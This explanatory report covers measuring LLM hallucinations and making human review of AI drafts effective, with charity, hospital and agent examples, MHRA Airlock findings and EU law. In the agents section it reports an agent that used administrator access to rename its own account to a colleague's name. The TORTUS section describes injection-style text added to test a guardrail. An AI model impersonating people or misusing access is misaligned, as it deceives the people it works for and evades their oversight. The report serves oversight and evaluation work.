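Staff find one hallucination for every seven drafts they open, up to 1,140 drafts. Beyond that, they would have to open more than 220 drafts to find each further hallucination, because the remaining scores no longer separate wrong drafts from sound ones.

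Some tools have a flat curve throughout. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for software that checks citations, plots false alarms instead of errors. One tool wrongly flagged 5.1% of valid citations when it judged every citation and 5.6% when it left out low-confidence cases. Sending that tool's low-confidence cases to a person would not make its other verdicts more reliable.

*Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) compared several signals for choosing which answers to review, using questions about company filings. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got about 30% of the questions wrong. When 20% of answers could be reviewed, selecting them by the model's ratings of its own answers sent reviewers 37% of the errors, and selecting them with a probe on the model's activations sent 45%. These figures imply that the error rate among unreviewed answers would be about 24% with the self-rating and 21% with the probe,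 compared with 30% under random selection.

The errors that don't get sent to review tend to be the ones the model repeats. Wang also looked at wrong answers that a model repeated in all eight extra attempts. Across three models, ranking answers by token probabilities, self-rating or both sent only 7% to 25% of these confident errors to review, while probes sent 26% to 40% at the same review capacity.

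### Choosing a threshold for a fixed capacity

The charity can set its threshold by working backwards from staff time:

1. Divide the available hours by the time per review. If staff have 47.5 hours for every 10,000 drafts, they can read 570, or 5.7%.
2. Run the detector on a large batch of recent drafts and find the score that 5.7% of them exceed. This needs no human labels.
3. Apply that threshold to a labelled batch to see how many errors it would leave. Here the answer is 144 in 10,000.
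4. If that is too many, add staff time, find a better detector or automate fewer kinds of letter. Lowering the threshold without adding time only creates a backlog or hurried reviews.

Staff can sometimes leave fewer errors by spending more time on each draft and reading fewer of them. Suppose the charity has 259 hours. Staff could read 3,109 drafts at five minutes each and leave 82 errors. Or they could read only the 1,140 most suspicious drafts and spend almost 14 minutes on each. If the slower reading raised the catch rate from 70% to 80%, it would leave 72 errors.

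The number of flags also varies from week to week. At 300 drafts a week, a threshold that flags 11.4% produces 34 flags on average, but 45 or more in one or two weeks a year. Staff with time to review exactly 34 would fall behind in almost half of all weeks. The charity should schedule more review time than the average week requires, and hold flagged drafts until staff have read them.

### Similar accuracy, different amounts of review

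Two models with the same error rate can need very different amounts of review, because one may indicate more reliably which of its answers are wrong. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, most of them at Scale AI, showed this in *READY or Not* (2026) with 16 systems and 750 clinical audit questions. One question was whether an intensive-care patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each system searched the patient's record, gave a verdict and stated its confidence. Verdicts below a confidence threshold went to a reviewer.

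The reliability of the whole arrangement is:

reliability = c × a + (1 − c) × h

Here c is coverage, a is the accuracy of the unreviewed verdicts, and h is the share of reviewed cases that end up right. The researchers chose each system's threshold on half of the cases, aiming for 81% reliability to leave a margin, then tested it unchanged on the other half. A system qualified if the lower 95% confidence limit on its reliability was at least 76%.

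| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy without review** | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| **AUROC of stated confidence** | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| **Cases sent to review** | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| **Accuracy of unreviewed verdicts** (calculated) | 78% | 84% |
| **Reliability with review** | 82.8% | 85.6% |
| **Lowest h that still qualifies** | 80.5% | 67.7% |

GPT-5.4 needed about a third more human review to meet the same target. If the researchers had picked cases at random, a person would have had to review just under half of all cases for either system to reach 81%, so choosing them by GPT-5.4's stated confidence saved relatively little work.

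No reviewer took part in this study. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that h was 90%, so review could not raise reliability above 90%. The last row of the table shows how much the results depend on that assumption. The freelancers who researched GPT-4's answers for Recchia and colleagues, who were not experts, ended up right about 74% of the time. If reviewers were only that accurate, Claude's threshold would still qualify, but GPT-5.4's would not.

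The exact gap between 39.2% and 29.6% is less certain than the general finding, because the researchers picked this pair for its similar accuracy and different confidence signals. A system that states only a few distinct confidence levels has only a few possible thresholds, so it may overshoot the target. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 had identical accuracy, and Qwen had the better signal, yet Qwen needed review of 61.9% of its outputs and MiniMax only 33.9%. A buyer would therefore learn more from comparing whole curves than from comparing review rates at a single target.

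The separate test on unseen cases was also useful. GLM-5.2 needed a review rate of only 10.9% and reached an estimated 76.2%, just above the target, but it failed because its lower confidence limit of 72.5% was below the target.

### When the detector and the reviewer miss the same errors

If the charity's staff read only flagged drafts, 88 of the 200 errors get past both the detector and the reviewers. The detector misses 20% of the errors, or 40, and the reviewers miss 30% of the remaining 160, or 48. Multiplying the two miss rates gives 6%, or 12 errors, which is too low because reviewers never see the 40 that the detector misses.

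Multiplication is still unsafe if staff read every draft, because it assumes that an error the detector misses is no harder for a person than any other. Suppose that 100 of the 200 errors are crude and 100 are plausible:

| | Crude | Plausible | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Errors** | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| **Missed by the detector** | 0 | 40 | 40 (20%) |
| **Missed by reviewers** | 5 | 55 | 60 (30%) |
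| **Missed by both** | 0 | 22 | 22 (11%) |

All 40 errors that the detector misses are plausible, and reviewers miss 55% of those. Twenty-two errors therefore get past both, nearly twice the 12 expected from the reviewers' overall miss rate of 30%. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) measures the value of a second checker by the chance that it catches what the first one missed. For these reviewers that chance is 18 in 40, or 45%, although they catch 70% of errors overall.

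Relying on the detector can make this worse, because a reviewer may assume that an unflagged draft is safe. *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) notes that people who read mammograms with computer-aided detection miss more cancers when the software fails. Adding a second AI checker may not help much. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that when a model reviews code from its own model family, the two together may miss nearly as many errors as one alone.

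Ordinary records do not show shared misses. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* makes this point about screening trials, where radiologists do not know which cancers they missed unless the disease shows up later. The charity can estimate its shared misses by having specialists check a random sample of unflagged drafts against its policies. If they check 2,000 of the 8,860 unflagged drafts, they should find about nine errors. That would suggest about 40 errors across all the unflagged drafts, with a 95% interval of about 18 to 76.

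Specialists have to do this, because the usual reviewers would miss many of the same errors. If those reviewers caught only four of the nine, the charity would estimate that the detector had missed 18 errors instead of 40.

The errors that the specialists find can then serve as models for seeded errors, which measure how often the usual reviewers miss the kinds of error that the detector misses. Ghanem recommends reporting shared failures separately for each kind of flaw, because two checkers can fail independently on one kind and together on another. For instance, the charity's detector and staff may miss wrong amounts independently of each other but overlook the same missing eligibility conditions.

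### If checking takes as long as doing the work

In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a preprint about policing, Relins and Birks (2026) raise a more basic objection to human review. Older AI tools gave an officer a score, such as a risk of reoffending, and the officer added context that the tool lacked. A language model instead produces the analysis that the officer would have written. To find an error in it, the officer must already know the right analysis, which makes the model's contribution redundant, or work it out, which means redoing the work. Relins and Birks therefore argue that an organisation cannot have both the time savings and meaningful oversight.

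Selective review is a good answer to the part of this argument about time. Writing 10,000 letters by hand, at 12 minutes each, takes 2,000 hours. If checking a letter also took 12 minutes, full review would save nothing, as Relins and Birks say. Checking only the 1,140 flagged letters would take 228 hours and save almost 90% of the time.

Checking an output is also often quicker than producing it. A housing officer can compare a deadline with the policy in much less time than it takes to write the letter. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether court claims met a list of legal requirements. With an AI assistant that cited the relevant passages, they were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and 24% to 34% faster. The task suited this kind of help because each requirement was a specific question and the answer was somewhere in the file.

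Selective review does not answer the rest of the objection. It depends on a detector that finds most of the errors, and an organisation can measure that only if specialists agree on what an error is. A summary of a police incident can mislead through emphasis, or by leaving out the detail that suggests a child is at risk. A detector that compares sentences with their source would not flag such a summary, and a reviewer could notice the omission only by reading the whole file. For work like this, the organisation would release most outputs unread, relying on a test that does not cover the worst mistakes. The objection is strong against using a model for open-ended analysis and much weaker against using one for letters whose main errors are wrong dates and amounts.

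Relins and Birks also doubt that anyone can sort outputs by severity in advance. An incident summary may look like routine paperwork until a supervisor uses it to decide whether to escalate a safeguarding concern. The charity can sort its letters fairly safely because it knows what each type is for. Its internal case summaries are harder to sort, so it should require a check whenever someone uses one to make a serious decision, even if nobody reviewed the summary when the model wrote it.

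### Agents and the number of approvals

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps and uses software tools to act as well as write. Many agents ask the user for permission along the way. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes the resulting approval fatigue, in which users keep approving requests but stop paying attention to them. Agents also produce plans, tool calls and intermediate results faster than anyone can read them.

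Suppose the charity replaces its drafting tool with an agent that takes 20 steps per case, such as searching the policies, reading the tenancy record, drafting the letter, updating the record and sending the letter. At 300 cases a week, approving every step means 6,000 approvals, and 25 hours of staff time allows 15 seconds for each. If staff approve only the two steps that change something outside the agent (updating the record and sending the letter), there are 600 approvals, with two and a half minutes for each.

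Mitchell and colleagues recommend restricting approvals in this way, grouping related actions so that a person can review them together, and letting software check whatever needs no judgement. They also suggest planting errors in the agent's output. Their position paper draws these remedies from earlier research and does not test them together.

Approving only the final actions is a weak check because the mistake may have been made many steps earlier. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The original error typically entered 18% of the way through, which would be around step four of the charity's 20. In 72% of the runs, something contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those, no agent acted on the contradiction. A language model annotated the runs, and the study covers only failures, so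 it does not show how often agents fail or recover.

One case in the paper shows how requiring a person's approval for a single action could help. An agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner for the location of some files. Logged in as an administrator, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. A person asked to approve the name change would probably have stopped it, while someone who saw only the later progress reports would have read that the agent was waiting for an answer.

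The charity could therefore add a third approval to each case, after the agent has found the policy and the tenancy record but before it drafts anything. That would make 900 approvals a week, at 100 seconds each. The screen should show the passages themselves, including any that conflict, because an agent that has overlooked the current policy will also leave it out of its summary.

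## Setting limits, monitoring and making the assurance case

After measuring a system's hallucination rate and how well its detector and reviewers perform, an organisation still has to decide whether to use the system. An assurance case sets out that decision so a sceptical colleague can challenge it. It states a claim about a particular use, the limits the system has to meet, the evidence that it meets them, and the gaps in that evidence.

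A hospital is a better example here than the housing charity, because regulators have published more about medical tools. Suppose a hospital wants a language model to draft discharge summaries, which tell a patient's family doctor what happened in hospital and what to do next. The hospital's figures are also hypothetical.

### The claim and its limits

The hospital could test the claim that when doctors on the adult medical wards use version 3 of the tool to draft discharge summaries, and read and sign each one, no more than 3% of the signed summaries contain a major error. Nobody can test the broader claim that a tool is safe. The narrower claim covers omissions as well as hallucinations, but not children's wards or later versions of the tool, which need their own tests.

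The 3% applies to signed summaries because those are what the family doctor receives. It is one of three limits, each for a different severity of error:

| Severity | Example | Doctors writing alone | Limit for signed summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Critical:** could cause death or lasting harm | Penicillin allergy left out | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| **Major:** could change diagnosis or treatment | Follow-up scan left out | 3% | 3% |
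| **Minor:** no effect on care | Wrong ward name | 10% | 15% |

The third column is the comparator, the error rate of current practice. To measure it, specialists label a mix of summaries from the tool and summaries that doctors wrote without it, not knowing which are which. The hospital accepts more minor errors than it has now because the tool saves time, but it wants fewer critical ones.

MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) shows why error limits should be compared with current practice. Some of the regulator's expert advisers thought automated transcription might need to make fewer than 1 error in 100, while clinicians acknowledged that they could not guarantee accuracy above 99% themselves. A limit far stricter than current practice could exclude a tool that would reduce errors. The report also records a proposal to combine the frequency of errors with their severity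 instead of relying on a single precision score.

Matching the human error rate is not always enough, because a faulty prompt can put the same mistake into every summary produced that day, whereas different doctors make different mistakes. The hospital should therefore check separately for kinds of error that its doctors did not make before.

The hospital would need about 6,000 summaries with no critical errors to show with 95% confidence that the critical error rate is below the limit of 1 in 2,000. It would do better to have ordinary software copy allergies and doses straight from the record, and to stop the model from writing in those fields.

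### The 2025 workshop's thresholds and tiers

Participants in the 2025 workshop that tested SmartGuideline suggested that developers could set a threshold, such as a maximum hallucination rate, before a product is approved and monitor it afterwards. Setting it first prevents a developer from choosing a limit that fits the results. According to MHRA, some participants also proposed three tiers of use:

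- **No-Go Areas** are uses in which an error could have severe consequences. A model should not operate there without human oversight.
- **Caution Zones** include clinical documentation and summaries, which need close human monitoring.
- **Safe Zones** include administrative support, help with clinical research, and patient engagement.

The discharge tool belongs in the middle tier. The tiers help in deciding where to look first, but they are too broad for setting limits. "Patient engagement" could mean an appointment reminder or a reply to someone with chest pain. In Biro and colleagues' experiment, the doctors missed most of the errors in draft replies to patients.

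MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop*, which covers a February 2026 meeting, gives two more reasons to look beyond the type of use. An error in summarising allergies carries a different risk from other errors in the same summary, and a low error rate can still put many patients at risk when a tool is widely used.

### A short assurance case for discharge summaries

The hospital's specialists label 1,000 random draft summaries and find major errors in 100 of them. A detector highlights 80 of the 100. Doctors read every draft, and in a seeded-error test they correct 85% of the highlighted errors and 50% of the others. At those rates, they would correct 68 of the 80 highlighted errors and 10 of the other 20. That leaves 22 errors in 1,000 summaries, or 2.2%, which is below the 3% limit.

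The case for major errors then rests on three smaller claims:

| Part | Claim | Evidence | Finding that would defeat the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| **System** | At most 13% of drafts contain a major error | 10% of 1,000 labelled drafts | A fresh random sample has a rate above 13% |
| **Detector** | It highlights at least 60% of major errors | 80 of 100 | It highlights fewer than 60%, perhaps because a new model makes subtler errors |
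| **Reviewer** | Doctors correct at least 75% of highlighted errors and 50% of the others | 85% and 50% in the seeded test | A later seeded test gives a catch rate below either figure |

Each of the limits of 13%, 60% and 75% is roughly where the residual error rate would reach 3% if nothing else changed. Several small declines together can still make the main claim false. For example, if 12% of drafts had major errors, the detector highlighted 70% of them and doctors corrected 80% of the highlighted ones, all three smaller claims would hold, but the residual error rate would be 3.5%.

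The hospital should therefore also test the main claim directly by having specialists reread a random sample of signed summaries. If they found 22 major errors in 1,000 summaries, the 95% interval would run from 1.5% to 3.3%, so the hospital could not yet rule out a rate above its limit. At the same error rate, a sample of 2,500 would lower the upper end to 2.9%. Until then, the hospital could run the tool as a trial on a few wards, but it should not claim to have met the limit.

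The case should list the gaps in the evidence, with an action for each:

- The test covered two wards, so other wards cannot use the tool until specialists have tested it on their patients.
- The seeded test may overstate the doctors' everyday catch rate, so specialists will reread 200 signed summaries a month to check.
- The specialists disagreed about whether some errors were major. The hospital will recalculate the result with every disputed error counted as major.

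If nobody can propose an action for a gap, the hospital should narrow the use until the gap no longer matters.

### What TORTUS found outside the laboratory

TORTUS is a commercial tool from the company whose staff carried out the CREOLA study of medical notes. It transcribes consultations and drafts notes and letters, which clinicians must review before adding them to a patient's record. TORTUS took part in the second phase of the AI Airlock, MHRA's programme for exploring with developers how to regulate medical AI. That phase covered seven products and ran from April 2025 to March 2026. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026) contains the company's account of its tests, which the company ran and analysed itself.

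It tested two safeguards. The Shell is a hallucination filter that compares a finished note with its sources, then removes or rewrites anything the sources do not support. The Context Guardrail screens extra text that a clinician types, to block instructions outside the tool's purpose, such as a request for a diagnosis.

The main measure was "drift". A note had drifted if it contained at least one unsupported statement that could affect a diagnosis, prescription or other clinical decision. For example, one note included the unsupported statement that a patient had no known exposure to asbestos at work, which could make a doctor less likely to consider an occupational lung disease. A language model, GPT-5.2, assessed the notes for drift.

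The company first used 100 simulated consultations and added text designed to change the tool's behaviour to every one. It then reran 580 real consultations in the background, without affecting the notes that clinicians received. The table gives the share of notes with drift:

| Safeguards switched on | Simulated consultations | Real consultations |
|---|---|---|
| **Neither** | 56% | 39% |
| **Guardrail only** | 42% | 30% |
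| **Filter only** | 13% | 17% |
| **Both** | 10% | 20% |

The filter significantly reduced drift in both the simulation and real use, but the guardrail did so only in the simulation. Its effect in real use was not significant (p = 0.36), which MHRA attributes to real users not trying to manipulate the system. Clinicians also typed extra text in only 15% of the real consultations, so the guardrail had nothing to screen in the rest. It may still be worth keeping as protection against deliberate misuse, but it should not count as evidence that ordinary notes are accurate.

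With the guardrail alone, the share of notes with drift fell from 39% to 30%, but the average share of each note affected barely changed, from 2.9% to 2.8%. Adding the guardrail to the filter coincided with slightly more drifted notes. Variation between runs may explain both the fall and the increase. MHRA's programme report describes drift as falling from 39% to 20% with guardrails active, but drift was 17% with the filter alone, so the reduction should be attributed to the filter.

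The company also reports a precision of 0.989 in real use. This is factual precision, the average share of a note's chunks of text that the transcript or the clinician's added text supports. It is not the share of notes without errors. If a note has 20 chunks and errors occur independently, a precision of 0.989 means that about one note in five contains something unsupported.

Precision also does not count omissions, which were nine times as common as hallucinations in the CREOLA notes. If the metric checks support in much the same way as the filter, it will miss many of the errors the filter missed.

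TORTUS's *Hardening The Shell*, an undated company page, claims that filtering raised the share of hallucination-free notes in production from 34% to 86%. The remaining 14% is hard to reconcile with the 20% of notes that had drift, since every drifted note contains something unsupported. The two figures may come from different notes or methods. Either per-note figure is more useful to a hospital than 0.989, because a doctor signs a whole note.

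For another part of the project, the company classified 53,681 real consultations from a single week. If 20% of the notes from that many consultations had drift, about 10,700 notes a week would contain a potentially consequential unsupported statement before review. Many of these statements may be harmless, because most of the drift in the simulated notes fell into the broad third category, "other" effects on clinical decisions. GPT-5.2 may also have misjudged some of them. Another candidate in the same programme confirmed that a language-model judge is not enough on its own.

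The number of these errors that reach the final record depends on how many the clinicians correct, but the project tested only the two software safeguards. If clinicians corrected 70% of the affected notes, about 3,200 a week would remain uncorrected. A hospital that bought TORTUS would have some evidence for the system and the filter, but it would have to measure how well its own reviewers correct errors.

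### Monitoring reviewers' attention

MHRA's *Advancing AI Regulation in Healthcare* (2026), a summary of the second phase, concludes that human review cannot be assumed to stay equally effective over time. When a tool is usually right, people may come to trust it and check less carefully, so they miss more of the remaining errors. This conclusion rests mainly on the judgement of workshop participants, not on a measured decline in reviewers' performance, though it fits the earlier research on vigilance that Ghanem cites.

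Less careful checking can cancel out an improvement in the model. Suppose an update to the discharge tool cuts its major errors from 10% of drafts to 5%, but the doctors relax and their overall catch rate falls from 78% to 50%. The residual error rate then rises from 2.2% to 2.5%.

Workshop participants suggested two indirect signs of a reviewer's attention that software can record for every draft. Review time is how long the reviewer takes to edit and approve the draft, and edit depth is how much of the text they change.

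Very short review times show that a doctor approved a summary without reading all of it. At 240 words a minute, for example, a 400-word summary takes 100 seconds to read, so ten seconds is not enough. Longer times are only weak evidence that the doctor read the summary, because the doctor may have answered the phone with it open.

Edit depth is as hard to interpret as the charity's edit log. Correcting a dose from 10 mg to 1 mg deletes a single character, so a small edit can fix a serious error. A fall in edits may mean that the drafts have improved or that reviewers are checking them less carefully.

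Repeating the seeded test can distinguish between these explanations. If review times and edits fall but doctors still correct 78% of the seeded errors, they have probably become faster without becoming careless. If they correct only 50%, the hospital has a problem even if nobody has complained.

Each round should use new errors of similar difficulty, so that doctors do not learn to recognise them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 60%, the hospital needs about 80 seeded errors in each round, and more if the same few doctors review them all. That is too many to run every week. Between rounds, the hospital can track review time and edit depth, and test early if either falls suddenly.

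### When to test again

An assurance case applies to the system and the people tested. The hospital should decide in advance which changes will require new evidence:

| Change | What may happen | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| **New model version** | Errors become rarer but harder to notice | System and detector, then reviewers with the new kinds of error |
| **New prompt or template** | The draft omits facts that it used to include | Hallucinations, omissions and the detector |
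| **New user group** | Nurses or junior doctors catch different errors | Reviewers |
| **New task or type of patient** | The old test set no longer resembles the work | Everything, with new limits |
| **Less review time or fewer checks** | More errors pass, although the model is the same | Reviewers and the residual error rate |
| **No known change** | Attention fades, or the supplier alters the model | A fixed test set monthly and a seeded test quarterly |

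The last row matters because companies in the Airlock reported that models from outside suppliers can change in ways that are hard to tie to a specific event. The row above it reflects MHRA's discussion of DeepX AI, a skin-cancer triage tool. Removing the clinician's confirmation of its results could alter the risk to patients even if the model doesn't change.

NHS England has a detailed plan of this kind for Safe Summarisation, its own tool for discharge summaries. For each change to the prompts, reference data, underlying model or monitoring, the plan specifies the evidence needed and requires a person to approve the change. The team monitors measures such as the hallucination rate and completeness during normal use, and applies the same measures to proposed changes. A change that fails to meet a threshold does not go ahead.

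The plan may treat a new model from the same family as a minor change and one that reasons differently as a major change.

Thresholds for action also need a clinical reason. At 53,681 notes a week, a rise in the error rate from 2.0% to 2.2% would be statistically significant, but its importance would depend on what the extra hundred or so errors were. For a rare disease, by contrast, a dangerous decline may affect too few patients to reach statistical significance. MHRA therefore recommends that manufacturers justify their thresholds on clinical as well as statistical grounds.

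Draft British regulations would let manufacturers agree a plan for future changes with an approved body, an organisation that assesses medical devices. The provisions would not cover Class I devices, the lowest-risk group, which manufacturers certify themselves. TORTUS is a Class I device, so no approved body checks how its manufacturer monitors it.

### What European law requires of human oversight

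Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context. As appropriate, the person in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of automation bias
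- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- intervene in its operation or stop it

Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

These duties concern whether people can oversee a system. They set no minimum catch rate and require no test. A provider could meet several of them with a clear screen, good instructions and a stop button, and still not know whether reviewers notice errors. A seeded test would be strong evidence that oversight is effective, but Article 14 does not mention one.

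The duties also apply only to high-risk systems. A product generally counts as high-risk if an outside body must assess its safety, so a note-taking tool that its manufacturer certifies alone may not qualify.

Article 14 was due to apply to the first high-risk systems in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a law amending the Act, postponed it when it entered into force on 27 July 2026 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

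Delays to the supporting standards were one of the European Commission's main reasons for proposing the postponement. CEN and CENELEC's draft on human oversight, prEN 18229-1, also covers logging and transparency. Once the Commission lists a finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, regulators will presume that a provider who follows it meets the duties it covers. A provider can use a draft as a guide, but regulators will not presume that following it meets those duties.

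Britain has a similar gap. MHRA recommends that manufacturers validate their oversight arrangements and monitor whether they still work. But its first recommendation is that MHRA itself provide guidance on how to show that oversight is meaningful and how to tell when it becomes less effective. MHRA's *AI Airlock* page reports that a third phase of the programme was announced on 6 October 2026, with an emphasis on tangible outputs.

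### VITAL's proposal to validate human review

One proposal for filling this gap comes from the pharmaceutical industry. In *VITAL*, Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026) set out a framework for validating AI agents used in drug development. They compared existing standards and regulations, including the EU AI Act, and found that these covered risk classification, governance and monitoring well but were weaker on how to show that an agent behaved acceptably at each step.

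VITAL treats human review as a control that an organisation has to specify and validate, like a restriction on which files an agent can open. The organisation first scores the risk as if no controls existed:

risk = autonomy × reversibility × transparency × patient impact

Autonomy runs from 1 to 10, and the other three are multipliers that start at 1. For the discharge tool, summarising scores 2 for autonomy. The multipliers are 1.25 because an error is only partly reversible once the summary has gone out, 1 because the sources are visible, and 3 because the summary affects direct patient care. The product is 7.5, which VITAL classes as moderate, but a separate rule raises anything that affects direct patient care to at least "very high".

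This formula does not include human review, so the hospital can't lower the tool's initial score by promising that a doctor will read every summary. It can count that review only afterwards, when it assesses the risk that remains with its controls in place.

The scores are illustrative. When Burugupalli and colleagues tried smaller multipliers, three of their four example uses moved down a category. The ranking was more stable, with the same uses at the top and bottom. The separate rule for patient care is therefore a safer guide for the hospital than the number 7.5.

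Under VITAL, oversight is effective only if the reviewer has enough information, authority and time to prevent the harm. For the discharge tool, this means a doctor can see the source of each statement, can reject a draft without permission, and does not have ten summaries to sign in the last five minutes of a shift. The reviewer must also check the work while the error is still visible, so the charity's agent needs approval before it drafts.

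These conditions are necessary, but Recchia and colleagues' second experiment showed that reviewers with time and access to information can still miss errors. VITAL's methods include tests of human review, but each organisation has to choose its own pass mark. The hospital could compare the catch rate from a seeded test with its limit.

VITAL's triggers for repeating the validation are mostly changes to the system or its use, such as a new model, prompt, data source or permission. MHRA's finding suggests also repeating it on a scheduled date, because reviewers' attention can fade when nothing else has changed. VITAL recommends continuously recording edits, overrides and rejections, but these records have the same weakness as edit depth.

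Most of the framework's authors work at AstraZeneca, IQVIA and NVIDIA, companies that develop or supply such systems. Nobody has yet shown that the framework leads to better decisions. Burugupalli and colleagues plan a 12- to 18-month study of three to five systems in at least two organisations. The study may measure whether independent assessors give the same system the same risk category, how long validation takes, and what share of the failures specified in advance the tests detect.
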